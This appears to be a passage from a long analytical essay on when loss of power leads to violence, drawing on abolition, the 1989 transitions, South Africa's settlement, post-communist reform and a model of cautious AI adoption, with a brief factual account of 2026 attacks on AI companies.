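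Powell's theory predicts that a group will fight before it loses power, because waiting would weaken it, while Turchin's predicts that people will rebel after their careers have collapsed. A believable guarantee could solve a commitment problem, but reducing elite overproduction would require more good positions or fewer people who want them. Heath points out that neither is easy. Paying for extra elite jobs is expensive and attracts more candidates, and Chinese parents have fiercely resisted their government's attempts to restrict access to higher education.

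Turchin's one well-known successful forecast, published in the journal *Nature* in 2010, was that political instability in the United States would grow over the following decade. But a single broad forecast can come true for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it.

Turchin builds on Jack Goldstone's work on revolutions. Heath also reports the two researchers' figure that about 75 percent of past societies in this predicament suffered some kind of political collapse, such as a revolution or civil war. The figure covers only societies that researchers judged to have reached that point, so it doesn't measure how likely a country is to get there. That judgement is difficult because "elite aspirants" might mean minor nobles in one century and law graduates in another, and a researcher who already knows that a state collapsed may more readily conclude that it had too many of them. The list of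 revolutionary lawyers has a similar weakness, since lawyers also run many stable governments.

Ideas may matter more than the theory allows. In a later edition of his book, Goldstone wrote that he had understated the role of ideology in starting revolutions. In his revised view, people need not only material hardship but also a story in which their rulers are unjust and change is necessary and possible. A reader quoted this passage in a comment on Turchin's essay and argued that today's United States has no such story, and too few young people for a revolt. Turchin agreed that the age group most prone to unrest was shrinking but considered its size a lesser cause. Another reader complained that the data on lawyers' salaries were old. Turchin replied that the gap between the two groups of lawyers had persisted, although the well-paid group was getting smaller.

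AI may well disrupt professional careers, but the claim that this will produce revolutionaries is much more speculative. The 44 percent figure is an estimate of the share of tasks that software could do, not a count of lawyers who have lost their jobs. Some of those who did lose their jobs would find other work, and disappointed people can also run for office or join a union.

### Attacks on AI companies

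Violence against the AI industry has already begun on a small scale. The clearest case is from San Francisco. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) alleges under oath that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old Texan threw a lit incendiary device at two neighbouring homes owned by an AI company's chief executive. The device set fire to the top of a gate, and nobody reported an injury. About an hour and a half later, he allegedly struck the glass doors of the company's headquarters with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and recovered incendiary devices, kerosene and a document that opposed AI, discussed human extinction and listed the names and addresses of industry leaders.

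The company was OpenAI and the executive was Sam Altman. The suspect faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). The explosives charge carries five to 20 years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty to a separate local charge of attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that his lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. That month, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

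Two other incidents that month are much less clear. On 12 April, San Francisco police arrested two people after possible gunfire near Altman's home, which Gizmodo covered under the headline *Home of OpenAI CEO Allegedly Attacked for a Second Time* (2026). But Hoodline (2026) reported that police booked the pair for negligently firing a gun, and that OpenAI told investigators the incident seemed unrelated to Altman. A few days before the firebombing, somebody shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. He said he found a note under his doormat that read "No data centers". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in mid-April that police had given no details of a suspect or a motive.

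In *War Against Technology*, an analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, Lubrano (2026) places these events in a longer series of attacks on technology in Europe and North America. The series includes arson in November 2025 at the building site of an AI data centre near Paris, though the account of who did it and why comes from an anonymous statement, not a court. Lubrano finds that the attacks had similar targets but were not a coordinated international campaign, and attributes most of them to lone individuals and small cells. Nobody keeps a complete database of anti-technology attacks, so it is hard to tell how fast they are increasing.

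The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* describes a pattern, also seen with some earlier technologies, in which people turn to violence when they blame a technology for serious harm, believe that no institution will help them, and can identify somebody responsible. The belief that no institution will help resembles the belief that a last chance is slipping away. However, the San Francisco case is poor evidence for either theory of revolt. The document police recovered was about extinction, not lost political influence or a failed career. The case also involved only one man, possibly in a mental health crisis, so it is a weak guide to how large groups behave.

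Most opponents of AI use peaceful methods. The Soufan Center (2026) describes communities that organised against data centres before construction began. It also describes Malaysia's first protest at a data-centre building site, where residents cited environmental and health concerns. Lubrano warns governments not to treat such critics as extremists, because this would support the extremists' claim that technology serves to control and suppress people, and could push more critics towards violence.

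## Slavery, communism and apartheid: when dismantling was bloody and when it was not

Britain freed about 800,000 enslaved people in the 1830s without a war. The United States freed nearly four million in the 1860s, during a war that killed about 700,000. Communist rule ended in Poland with an election and in Romania with more than a thousand deaths. If commitment problems cause fighting, part of the difference should come from whether the people giving up power could rely on the promises they received. The cases are easier to compare if we ask what the old group stood to lose, what anyone offered it, who could enforce the offer, and whether its soldiers and police stayed loyal.

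### Haiti: promises nobody believed

In 1789 the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had nearly half a million enslaved people and fewer than 40,000 whites. The planters' wealth depended entirely on slavery. When enslaved people in the north revolted in 1791, their leaders at first demanded freedom for themselves, extra free days each week for the other enslaved people and an end to whipping, but not an end to slavery. The colonists refused to negotiate, according to a timeline on the website The Haitian Revolution.

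Two years later, French officials in the colony, short of troops and facing both white royalists and foreign invaders, freed the enslaved to win their support. The government in Paris extended abolition to all French colonies in 1794 and paid the owners nothing. Britain tried to take Saint-Domingue and sent more than 20,000 soldiers in the 1790s, according to Geggus's *The British Army and the Slave Revolt*, but gave up in 1798.

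In 1802 France had a chance to regain Saint-Domingue without a long war. Napoleon sent an army, and Toussaint Louverture, the Black general who governed the colony, surrendered after several battles. His commanders Jean-Jacques Dessalines and Henry Christophe joined the French. But the French then lured Toussaint into a trap and shipped him to prison in France. After news arrived that France had restored slavery in Guadeloupe, another of its colonies, the people of Saint-Domingue had no reason to believe its promise that they would stay free. According to Island Luminous, the news made Napoleon's intentions clear, and Black and mixed-race forces united against him.

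Yellow fever destroyed the French army. Montana State University says it killed up to 50,000 of the troops and that only about 3,000 returned to France. Estimates of Black and mixed-race deaths over the whole revolution run to about 200,000, though nobody kept count. Both sides carried out massacres. In 1804, after independence, Dessalines's soldiers killed most of the remaining white population, probably between 3,000 and 7,000 people. Girard, a historian of the period, calls these killings a genocide.

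The former owners eventually got some money. In 1825 France demanded 150 million francs for their losses in return for recognising Haiti, and later cut the total to 90 million. Haiti had to borrow to pay, and it repaid the last of the related loans in 1947.

### Britain: a payment the owners could rely on

British planters also stood to lose all the people they held as property, but they could not resist by force. In Jamaica, enslaved people outnumbered whites by about ten to one, and the planters needed British soldiers to keep control. Their power lay in Parliament, where their lobby, the West India Interest, had delayed abolition for decades.

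Baker (2024), in *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*, describes how that power weakened. Around 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rose up at Christmas 1831. The rebels killed 14 whites, and the authorities killed several hundred rebels, many by execution. Reports of the repression led members of Parliament to call for immediate emancipation, to avoid more bloodshed and a civil war in the colonies. The electoral reform of 1832 then abolished most of the "rotten boroughs", tiny constituencies where planters could place allies. At the next election, voters chose more than 200 members who had pledged to end slavery.

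The planters could no longer stop abolition, but they were still strong enough to demand compensation for it. The Act of 1833 gave them £20 million, equal to 40 percent of government spending that year, and gave the enslaved nothing. It freed children under six at once, but everyone else had to work for their former owners without pay for up to six years, a system called apprenticeship. Bennett and Dawkins value this forced labour at £27 million. For each of the 800,000 enslaved people, owners therefore received £25 in cash and about £34 in unpaid work, so the enslaved themselves supplied more than half of the compensation. Apprenticeship ended in 1838, earlier than planned.

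Owners could trust this offer because it came from a Parliament that had always protected property and in which they still had seats. Parliament also commanded the army and navy, so owners who refused the offer could not have resisted for long.

### The United States: an offer without money behind it

Slaveholders in the American South controlled their state governments and militias, and they had far more to lose. They had invested about $3 billion in enslaved people, 12 to 15 percent of the country's real wealth, according to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Causes, Costs and Consequences*.

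Before the Civil War, nobody in Washington threatened to take slaveholders' wealth in enslaved people immediately. Abraham Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it already existed, and in March 1861 Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have guaranteed this promise. Seven states had left the Union by then. The free states were growing faster than the slave states, and Southern leaders expected a future majority to break any promise Lincoln made.

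Lincoln aimed his offers of money mainly at the slave states that had stayed in the Union. He started with Delaware, the smallest, and drafted a bill himself in late 1861. There was too much opposition for his allies even to introduce it, as the historian John Hope Franklin recounts in Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Compensated Emancipation*. In March 1862 he proposed that the federal government should pay any state that adopted gradual emancipation. He set out the sums in Lincoln, in *Letter to James A McDougal*:

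| | Enslaved people | Cost at $400 each | Days of war at $2 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | 1,798 | $719,200 | Less than half a day |
| Delaware, Maryland, Kentucky, Missouri and the District of Columbia | 432,622 | $173,048,800 | Less than 87 days |

The states' representatives in Congress still rejected the plan, by twenty to eight according to Ball (2013) in *Appeal to Border-State Representatives for Compensated Emancipation*. A Maryland newspaper of the time, preserved by the regional history library WHILBR, listed twenty members against the plan and seven for it. It also pointed out that Congress had failed to pass the bill providing $200 million for the scheme, so the states had "no assurance" of being paid. The paper had no doubt that Maryland would have accepted if Congress had voted the money.

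The representatives also suspected that a compulsory scheme would follow if they refused a voluntary one. Lincoln privately assured them that he had no such plan. According to Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Border States*, he refused their request to publish the assurance because it would have meant a public quarrel with Horace Greeley, an influential antislavery editor. Lincoln could break a private promise with little consequence, so it gave the owners little security.

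In July 1862 Lincoln told border-state congressmen that the war would by then be "substantially ended" if they had all supported his plan for compensated emancipation in March (University of Maryland, *The President to Congressional Representatives from the Border States*). That was probably too hopeful, since the Confederate states had the same offer and ignored it. But refusing was a bad decision for slave owners in the border states. Maryland and Missouri abolished slavery before the war ended, a constitutional amendment abolished it nationwide in December 1865, and most owners got nothing. Owners in the District of Columbia, where Congress had direct authority, had received up to $300 for each person freed.

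On paper, both the North and the South would have gained from a buyout of slaveholders that prevented the Civil War. The economist Claudia Goldin put the market value of everyone enslaved in 1860 at $2.7 billion, according to the newspaper Creative Loafing, while the direct costs of the war to the two sides came to more than $6 billion. But $2.7 billion was more than forty years of federal spending at the 1860 rate, whereas Britain had bought out its slaveholders for less than half a year of its government's spending.

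Econlib's *Slavery Compensation and the Limits of Economics* argues that American slaveholders would probably have refused any price for emancipation. After the Civil War, white Southerners used violence and then a century of segregation to keep Black people down, even though it made the region poorer. That is easier to explain if they wanted domination than if they wanted money. The argument is persuasive, though it infers what slaveholders would have accepted in 1860 from what they did after losing a war. The essay is less convincing when it cites Britain as a case of abolition without bloodshed, because it leaves out the revolt in Jamaica.

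The Confederate army fought for four years. In *New Estimates of US Civil War mortality from full-census records*, Barceló, Jensen and colleagues (2024) compare census records from before and after the war and estimate that the war killed 698,000 people (range about 647,000 to 749,000), or about one for every six who became free. The traditional figure was 618,000, and an influential 2011 estimate was about 750,000. Among native-born white males aged 5 to 44 in 1860, the war killed about 13 percent in the Confederate states and 5 percent in the North.

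### Poland and China on the same day

On 4 June 1989 Poles voted in a partly free election, and Chinese soldiers finished clearing protesters out of central Beijing.

Poland's Communist Party faced strikes, heavy foreign debt and a Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who did not want to send troops to rescue it. In February 1989 it opened talks with Solidarity, the trade union it had banned under martial law. The party stood to lose its monopoly on government, and its officials feared for their careers and possibly their freedom. The deal reached in April looked safe because it reserved 65 percent of the seats in the lower house for the party and its allies, leaving only the rest and a new, weaker senate open to competition. Both sides expected General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who had imposed martial law in 1981, to become president.

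Solidarity won every lower-house seat it was allowed to contest and 99 of the 100 in the senate. Two small parties that had served the communists for four decades then changed sides, and the communists lost the majority that the reserved seats had given them. In August Tadeusz Mazowiecki became the first non-communist prime minister in the Soviet bloc. The communists didn't send in the army, partly because they still had a lot to lose. Jaruzelski had become president by a single vote, with the quiet help of some Solidarity members, and communists kept the ministries in charge of the army and the police. Because they still commanded the troops, they didn't need a court to enforce these guarantees.

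The guarantees lasted about a year. By the end of 1990 the communist ministers and Jaruzelski had left office, and the party had dissolved itself. Nobody was killed in the election or the change of government, although three priests linked to the opposition died in suspicious circumstances in 1989, and the repression after 1981 had killed dozens of people.

The Chinese protesters asked for less than Solidarity got. Most wanted talks with the government, a freer press and action against corruption. Zhao Ziyang, the head of the Communist Party, favoured dialogue, but Deng Xiaoping and other veteran leaders removed him and declared martial law. Crowds blocked the first troops in May. Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters, and a military court later sent him to prison. His army entered Beijing under other commanders, along with units from distant provinces.

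Xu's refusal could have started a mutiny if other generals had expected one, but they didn't, and obeying was safer. The government admitted to between 200 and 300 deaths, including soldiers. Most outside estimates range from several hundred to a few thousand, and a British diplomatic cable gave 10,000, based on second-hand information.

Deng feared that a small concession would lead to much larger ones. Poland soon gave him some evidence. Its communists lost control of the government less than three months after they allowed competition for about a third of the seats in the lower house. When a deal turns out badly for one old regime, others may learn not to negotiate.

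### Leipzig and Romania

East Germany's leaders had publicly approved of the killings in Beijing, so people in Leipzig had good reason to be afraid on 9 October 1989. Weekly protests there had grown from a few thousand people to perhaps 20,000. The authorities assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and hospitals prepared for casualties, but about 70,000 people still marched.

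Nobody fired on the marchers. The conductor Kurt Masur and five other local figures, three of them party officials, had called for calm in a message broadcast over the city's loudspeakers. The acting local party leader, facing a much bigger crowd than he had planned for, telephoned Berlin for instructions. Egon Krenz, the senior official he reached, called back with an answer only after most of the marchers had passed. By then the local leadership had already pulled back its forces. More than 100,000 people marched the following Monday, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

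Nobody had promised East Germany's rulers seats, pensions or a pardon in return for giving up power, and a court later sent Krenz to prison over the shooting of people who tried to cross the Wall. The outcome in Leipzig depended instead on officials who did not want to be responsible for a massacre, and on the several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers in the country, who stayed in their barracks.

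Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had filled high offices with his relatives and kept his distance from Moscow. He would lose everything if he fell, and nobody offered him a safe way out. On 17 December his forces shot protesters in the city of Timișoara. On 22 December the army changed sides, and on Christmas Day soldiers shot Ceaușescu and his wife after a trial that lasted about an hour.

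By the official count, 1,104 people died in Romania's 1989 revolution, only 162 of them before Nicolae Ceaușescu fled. The other 942, or 85 percent, died after the army had joined the revolution. Soldiers and armed civilians fired at one another because they believed loyalist "terrorists" were attacking, and the new leaders' broadcasts helped to spread the rumours. Prosecutors later charged Ion Iliescu, who took over as president, with crimes against humanity for his part in this. He denied responsibility and died in 2025 before any verdict. An army's defection may decide who wins, but many people can still be killed afterwards, especially if soldiers can't tell who is on which side.

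### South Africa's settlement

Apartheid kept national power in the hands of white South Africans, who were about 13 percent of the population. By 1990 the government could not end the revolt in the Black townships or escape foreign sanctions, but the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, had no prospect of defeating the army. President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC in February 1990 and released Nelson Mandela. Whites stood to lose control of the state, and many Afrikaners, the largest white group, also stood to lose secure government jobs.

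Talks broke down in 1992 after a massacre in the township of Boipatong. Joe Slovo, a communist leader allied with the ANC, then proposed a way forward. He argued that the ANC was not dealing with a defeated enemy, and that soldiers and officials who expected to lose everything could wreck a new democracy. His "sunset clauses" would give the old elite protection for a limited time. The interim constitution of 1993 contained several guarantees of this kind:

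- For up to five years, any party with at least 5 percent of the seats in the national assembly could claim a share of the cabinet, and any party with 20 percent could name a deputy president.
- Civil servants kept their jobs and pensions.
- People who had committed political crimes could get an amnesty.
- Property rights had constitutional protection.

The parties also agreed on 34 principles that the permanent constitution had to respect, and a new Constitutional Court would check that it did. In 1996 the court sent the first draft back because parts of it did not comply. This was a stronger guarantee than a politician's word. Both sides also had reason to keep the deal, since each could badly hurt the other if it collapsed. The army still had mostly white commanders, and the ANC could call millions of workers out on strike.

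The security forces mostly obeyed the government, but a judicial inquiry found evidence in 1994 that senior police officers had helped to arm Inkatha, a Zulu nationalist movement that was fighting the ANC. Constand Viljoen, a former head of the armed forces, was organising thousands of armed Afrikaners who wanted their own state. In March 1994 some of them went to prop up the ruler of Bophuthatswana, one of the territories that apartheid had set aside for Black people. The ruler's own soldiers mutinied, and the expedition ended in humiliation. Viljoen then decided to stand in the election rather than resist it.

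De Klerk's party won 20.4 percent of the vote in April 1994, just enough to make him a deputy president under Mandela. The party left the government in 1996, three years before power sharing was due to expire, and no white revolt followed.

About 14,000 people, most of them Black, died in political violence in South Africa between 1990 and 1994. Relative to population, that is about seven times the toll of the Romanian revolution. Many died in fighting between supporters of the ANC and Inkatha in Natal and around Johannesburg. South Africa's transition is known as peaceful because the country avoided the civil war that many people expected, and because its leaders kept talking during the violence.

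### What separates the cases

| Case | What the old group could lose | Offer | Who could enforce it | Its forces | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti | Enslaved labour, land, finally their lives | Modest rebel terms in 1791, which they refused | Nobody | Fought on, but disease destroyed the French army | Probably over 200,000 |
| British colonies | Enslaved labour | £20 million and years of unpaid work | Parliament | Obeyed Parliament | Hundreds, in the revolt of 1831–32 |
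| United States | Enslaved labour and political control | Money for any state that adopted gradual emancipation, aimed mainly at loyal ones | Congress, which did not vote the funds | Fought until defeat | About 698,000 |
| Poland | Monopoly on government | Reserved seats, presidency, key ministries | The communists, through the army | Loyal, but stayed out | Almost none |
| Leipzig | Monopoly on government | None | Nobody | Held back | None |
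| Romania | Everything, for Ceaușescu | None | Nobody | Fired, then changed sides | 1,104 |
| China | Monopoly on government, as Deng saw it | Dialogue, which the leaders refused | Nobody | One general refused, the rest obeyed | Hundreds or thousands |
| South Africa | Political control and state jobs | Power sharing, jobs, amnesty | Both sides, then a court | Mostly loyal to the government | About 14,000 |

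The size of the loss does not explain why some cases were peaceful and others bloody. British and American planters both lost their legal ownership of enslaved people, but only American abolition took a war. Poland's communists gave up the monopoly on power that China's killed to keep. An offer to those who stood to lose was neither sufficient nor necessary for a peaceful outcome. Delaware refused compensation that would have cost less than half a day of the Civil War, and the 1989 protests in Leipzig ended peacefully without any offer.

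The entrenched group's ability to fight better explains why some cases were bloody and others were not. Jamaican planters depended on the army of the government that was abolishing slavery, while American slaveholders could raise their own. The communist governments of Poland and East Germany had relied on the threat of Soviet tanks, which they lost. The governments of China and Romania had long managed without Soviet troops by 1989, when both opened fire on protesters.

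Among groups that could have fought, whether they did seems to have depended a good deal on whether their protection could be enforced after they gave up power. South Africa's whites and Poland's communists gave up power while they still had soldiers, courts or ministries to protect them during the change. Southern slaveholders in 1861 saw no such protection against a future majority, and Haitians in 1802 saw none against Napoleon. Poland and South Africa reached deals because each side needed the other's cooperation, and Leipzig stayed calm because officials hesitated. With an automated army, a ruling group could do without both its opponents' cooperation and officials who might hesitate.

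Prior violence doesn't distinguish the bloody cases from the peaceful ones either, because nearly all of them had some. Jamaica's revolt helped bring about Britain's peaceful abolition, and years of unrest preceded the talks in Poland and South Africa, so the negotiators don't deserve all the credit.

Eight cases can't prove any of this. They differ in dozens of ways, so almost any factor will seem to fit in hindsight. Gorbachev alone may account for most of the difference between Leipzig and Beijing. The cases also influenced one another. Leipzig's marchers and officials had both seen the pictures from Beijing, and de Klerk said that the collapse of Soviet communism had made it easier to lift the ban on the ANC. Other cases might suggest different lessons. Brazil, for example, freed its last 700,000 or so enslaved people in 1888 without a war and without paying the owners. Many angry planters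 then abandoned the monarchy, and a nearly bloodless coup ended it the next year.

### Paying and pardoning wrongdoers

The British government compensated slave owners and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. It borrowed the money, and taxpayers, including descendants of the enslaved, finished repaying the debt in 2015. The objections to such deals are that they reward a crime and may encourage the next one, because a group that sees others receive money or pardons for giving up power has a reason to hold out for the same.

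Defenders of exit deals reply that refusing a deal also has victims, and that they are usually not the people who refused it. If £20 million prevented even a small war in the Caribbean, most of the dead would have been Black. The same reasoning supported amnesty in South Africa. The family of Steve Biko, an activist whom police beat to death in 1977, went to court to stop the amnesty because it took away their right to prosecute or sue his killers. The Constitutional Court ruled against them in 1996. The judges accepted that the families had a real grievance, but thought that without amnesty there might have been no settlement and the killers would have had no reason to tell the truth.

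This reply is strong when war is the likely alternative, but much weaker when the old group is bluffing. British planters could not have fought for long, so compensating them won votes in Parliament and sped up abolition. Parliament might have abolished slavery for less money, perhaps a few years later. That delay would also have done harm, because deaths among the enslaved outnumbered births on the sugar islands.

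Counting only the deaths in a transition can therefore favour slow deals too much. In his letter about costs, Lincoln gave 1 January 1882 as an example of when a state might end slavery. The war freed everyone by the end of 1865. A peaceful bargain on his terms could have kept some of the 432,622 people in his table enslaved for another sixteen years, and nobody proposed to ask them about it. Comparing death tolls can't settle whether that would have been better than the war.

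A government can buy out an old elite and also compensate its victims. Parliament could have paid both the slave owners and the people they had enslaved, but it paid only the owners because only they had votes and seats. South Africa did a little better. Its Truth and Reconciliation Commission recommended payments to victims over six years, but the government gave them a single sum of 30,000 rand each, much less than the commission had proposed. White South Africans kept most of their wealth. A 2017 government audit found that they still owned 72 percent of the farmland held by individuals.

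The commission's amnesty was harder to get than its critics had feared. Applicants had to show that their crime was political and disclose everything they knew about it. Of 7,112 applicants, only 849 succeeded. Prosecutors were supposed to pursue those who failed or never applied, but they mostly did not. The commission referred about 300 cases to them, and very few reached court. In 2025, after families of the dead had sued the government, President Cyril Ramaphosa set up an inquiry into whether politicians had blocked the prosecutions. By then, many of the suspects had died without telling the commission anything.

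## Rapid change or caution

In 1792 the politician Edmund Burke sent a British minister a plan for ending slavery in stages. It would have given enslaved people schooling, protected their marriages and let some of them buy their freedom. Burke supported reform, and had defended the American colonists and attacked British misrule in India. But he opposed sudden political change, and his *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) is the best-known argument against it.

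### The case for small steps

Burke thought that any one person's stock of reason is small and that old institutions preserve the experience of many generations. A reformer who abolishes one may learn its purpose only after it is gone. The French revolutionaries had weakened the crown, the church, the nobility and army discipline at once, and Burke predicted that a popular general would take control of the country. Napoleon seized power nine years later.

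The argument's weakness is that an institution can last because it suits the people who run it. Slavery in the British Caribbean, for example, was more than 150 years old when Burke drafted his plan.

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a different reason for caution in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that reformers will make mistakes, so they should work in a way that makes mistakes easy to find and correct. If a government changes one thing, such as how it insures people against unemployment, it can see what happens and try again. If it rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint, it can't tell which change caused which result. Popper added that such a project needs a few people with great power, who will come to treat complaints as obstruction and so stop hearing about their errors. He accepted violence only against a tyranny that left no peaceful route to reform, and only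 to set up a democracy.

In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), the political scientist Samuel Huntington asked why so many newly independent countries had coups and riots while they were getting richer and better educated. He summed up his answer in three ratios:

social mobilisation ÷ economic development = social frustration

social frustration ÷ opportunities to move up = political participation

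political participation ÷ strength of political institutions = political instability

Social mobilisation means the spread of schooling, city life and mass media, which raises people's expectations. If expectations grow faster than the economy, people become frustrated. If they can't get ahead by changing jobs or moving, they turn to politics. Parties, courts and parliaments can absorb their demands if they are strong enough, but these institutions take decades to build. Frustration has no standard unit of measurement, so the ratios between these factors can't produce a forecast, but they do explain why the same reform might be safe in one country and dangerous in another.

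Huntington cared more about how well a government could govern than about whether it was democratic. In 1968 he grouped the Soviet Union with the United States and Britain as countries whose governments could govern effectively, but the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Institutions that look strong may only be good at preventing challenges.

### The case for speed

Parliament tried a version of Burke's approach. In 1823 it resolved to improve the treatment of enslaved people to prepare them for eventual freedom, and left much of the work to colonial assemblies that the planters controlled. The assemblies stalled. Elizabeth Heyrick, an English campaigner, argued in *Immediate, not Gradual Abolition* (1824) that a gradual plan mainly helped the slaveholders, because it calmed the public while nothing changed. In 1830 Britain's main antislavery society dropped the word "gradual" from its aims,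 partly under pressure from women's groups that supplied much of its money.

American school desegregation followed a similar course. The Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, and a year later told local authorities to comply "with all deliberate speed". White politicians in the South used the time to organise resistance. One Virginia county closed all its public schools for five years rather than integrate them. In 1963 Martin Luther King wrote from a Birmingham jail that "wait" had almost always meant "never". A decade after the first ruling, only about 2 percent of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children.

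Delay therefore prolongs the injustice and gives the entrenched group time to regroup. Popper's method assumes that whoever takes the first small step will still be able to take the second.

Slow reform can also end in revolt. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), Alexis de Tocqueville concluded from the French Revolution of 1789 that "the most dangerous moment for a bad government" is usually when it begins to reform. He argued that people put up with a grievance while it seems inevitable, but stop once they see it could be removed. He noted that the revolution was strongest around Paris, where the old order had already weakened most, and that it faced armed resistance in parts of western France where that order was more intact.

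In *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (2015), Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Tricia Olsen examined that question using records of peasant unrest in Russia. After Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861, unrest rose sharply among them compared with peasants who had not been serfs. The researchers put much of this down to the terms, which made former serfs pay for land, and to local nobles' influence over how officials applied the reform. The danger may therefore come less from reform itself than from raising hopes and then leaving the old elite in charge of the changes.

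Tocqueville's warning could be a reason for a ruler never to start reforming, as Deng Xiaoping more or less did in 1989, or for a reformer to finish quickly. Huntington worried about disorder, but he recommended combining gradual and rapid change. He thought a reformer should take up issues one at a time, so that the opponents of different reforms never unite, but settle each issue before its opponents can organise. His model was Mustafa Kemal, the founder of modern Turkey, who dealt with the monarchy, the religious courts and the alphabet in turn.

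### Economic reform after communism

After communism collapsed, about two dozen countries faced the same problem at nearly the same time. On 1 January 1990 Poland freed most prices, cut subsidies and opened its borders to trade. Leszek Balcerowicz, the finance minister, believed that a new government has a short period of "extraordinary politics" in which the public will accept painful measures, and that it should act before ordinary interest groups recover. Poland's output fell for two years and then grew strongly. Russia freed most prices in 1992, and its output fell by about 40 percent over the decade.

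"Fast" and "slow" describe particular policies better than they describe whole countries. Poland, which supporters of speed often cite, freed prices quickly but took years to sell its large state companies. Russia, whose collapse supporters of caution cite, gave away much of its industry in about two years yet kept some important prices under control. Supporters of caution also cite China's steady growth under gradual reform, but China started with most of its people on farms, where families could produce more as soon as the state let them sell their crops.

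In *Winners Take All* (1998), the political scientist Joel Hellman found that the main obstacle to completing reforms was people who had already gained from them. Managers who had taken over state companies stripped them of assets and opposed rules that would have restrained them. Bankers who profited from inflation opposed measures to end it. Local officials kept out new businesses that would have competed with the ones that paid them. Most economists had expected resistance to come from the losers, such as workers in failing factories, and so had advised governments to protect reformers from voters.

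These people did best from a half-finished reform. Suppose a government lets private traders export oil but still fixes the price at home far below the world price. Anyone with an export licence can buy cheaply and sell dearly. With invented figures for national income:

| | Oil traders | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reform | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Exports free, home price fixed | 30 | 60 | 90 |
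| Full reform | 5 | 125 | 130 |

Finishing the reform would make the country 40 richer but cost the traders 25. They could spend 10 on politicians to block it and still be 15 better off than if it went through. The traders are few and have a lot at stake, as in Olson's account of lobbying.

Hellman also found that reform went furthest where governments faced frequent elections and often lost them, and that it stalled where leaders were secure. This is evidence against relying on a strong leader to push change through. His findings support finishing reforms over starting them slowly, but they support political competition even more. The evidence comes from a small group of countries, though, and the most competitive ones, such as Poland and Hungary, were also close to Western Europe and hoped to join the European Union. That hope may explain both their elections and their reforms.

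### Whether mass privatisation raised deaths

Male life expectancy in Russia fell from about 64 in 1990 to below 58 in 1994. In *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (2009), David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee blamed part of the rise in deaths on the speed of privatisation. They compared death rates among men of working age across the post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it had transferred at least a quarter of its large state companies within two years, through vouchers or giveaways to insiders. Mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8 percent rise in the men's death rate. It was also associated with much higher male unemployment, and Soviet factories had often provided clinics and housing as well as wages. Mass privatisation had no clear effect on death rates in countries where more than 45 percent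 of people belonged to a church, union, club or similar organisation.

John Earle and Scott Gehlbach replied in 2010 that the result disappeared when they recalculated which years counted as mass privatisation, allowed a short delay before the policy could affect deaths, or accounted for each country's existing trend. Within Russia, they found no sign that regions which privatised more had more deaths in the early 1990s. Stuckler and colleagues stood by their result.

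Alcohol is a rival explanation for the rise in Russian deaths in the 1990s. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against drinking cut deaths sharply from 1985, and Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller (2013) calculated that the end of the campaign accounts for a large share of the later rise. Some of the men who died in the 1990s would have died earlier without the campaign. The Czech Republic is also hard to reconcile with the view that rapid privatisation raised death rates, because it privatised quickly with vouchers and its death rates kept falling.

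Later research compared individual towns. Aytalina Azarova and colleagues (2017) asked people in Russian towns that depended on one industry about relatives who had died. After adjusting for drinking, smoking and poverty, working-age men had a death rate about 13 percent higher in towns that privatised fast than in towns that privatised slowly, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 26 percent. Comparing similar towns in one country avoids many of the problems in the earlier work. Fast privatisation probably killed some people in places that had nothing to replace the factory, but the evidence doesn't support blaming it for most of Russia's extra deaths.

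### When waiting pays

The dispute over Russia came after the privatisation, and reversing it could not have brought back the dead. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman included irreversible harm in their model of new technology in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a technology such as AI makes each industry that adopts it grow faster, but it might cause a disaster. Nobody knows at first whether it will, and people become more confident that it won't as time passes without one. If a disaster does happen, some industries can't go back to their old methods.

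Suppose an AI system would add 10 a year to a country's income if it is safe and take away 30 a year if it is not. There is a 20 percent chance that it is unsafe, and in a year's time everyone will know. The expected gain from using it this year is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

If the country can drop an unsafe system, it should adopt the system now for a gain of 2. But if the damage would continue for another ten years whatever anyone did, adopting early also brings an expected loss of 0.2 × 30 × 10 = 60, so waiting a year is better by 58.

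A system twice as powerful, which doubled both the gain and the damage, would raise the loss from haste from 58 to 116. Acemoglu and Lensman's full model also finds that a more productive technology calls for slower adoption when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power. The best path starts slowly and speeds up as the danger recedes. Companies left to themselves will go too fast because they don't bear all the harm. A single tax rate for every industry helps but usually isn't enough, since a mistake does more damage in some industries than in others.

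In this example, people learn about the danger whether or not anyone uses the system. If the danger appears only when the system is used, waiting teaches people little and small trials are better, as Popper advised. But trials need someone who can stop them. Lock-in is a clear case of irreversible harm, because the people who could have corrected the mistake have lost the power to do so.

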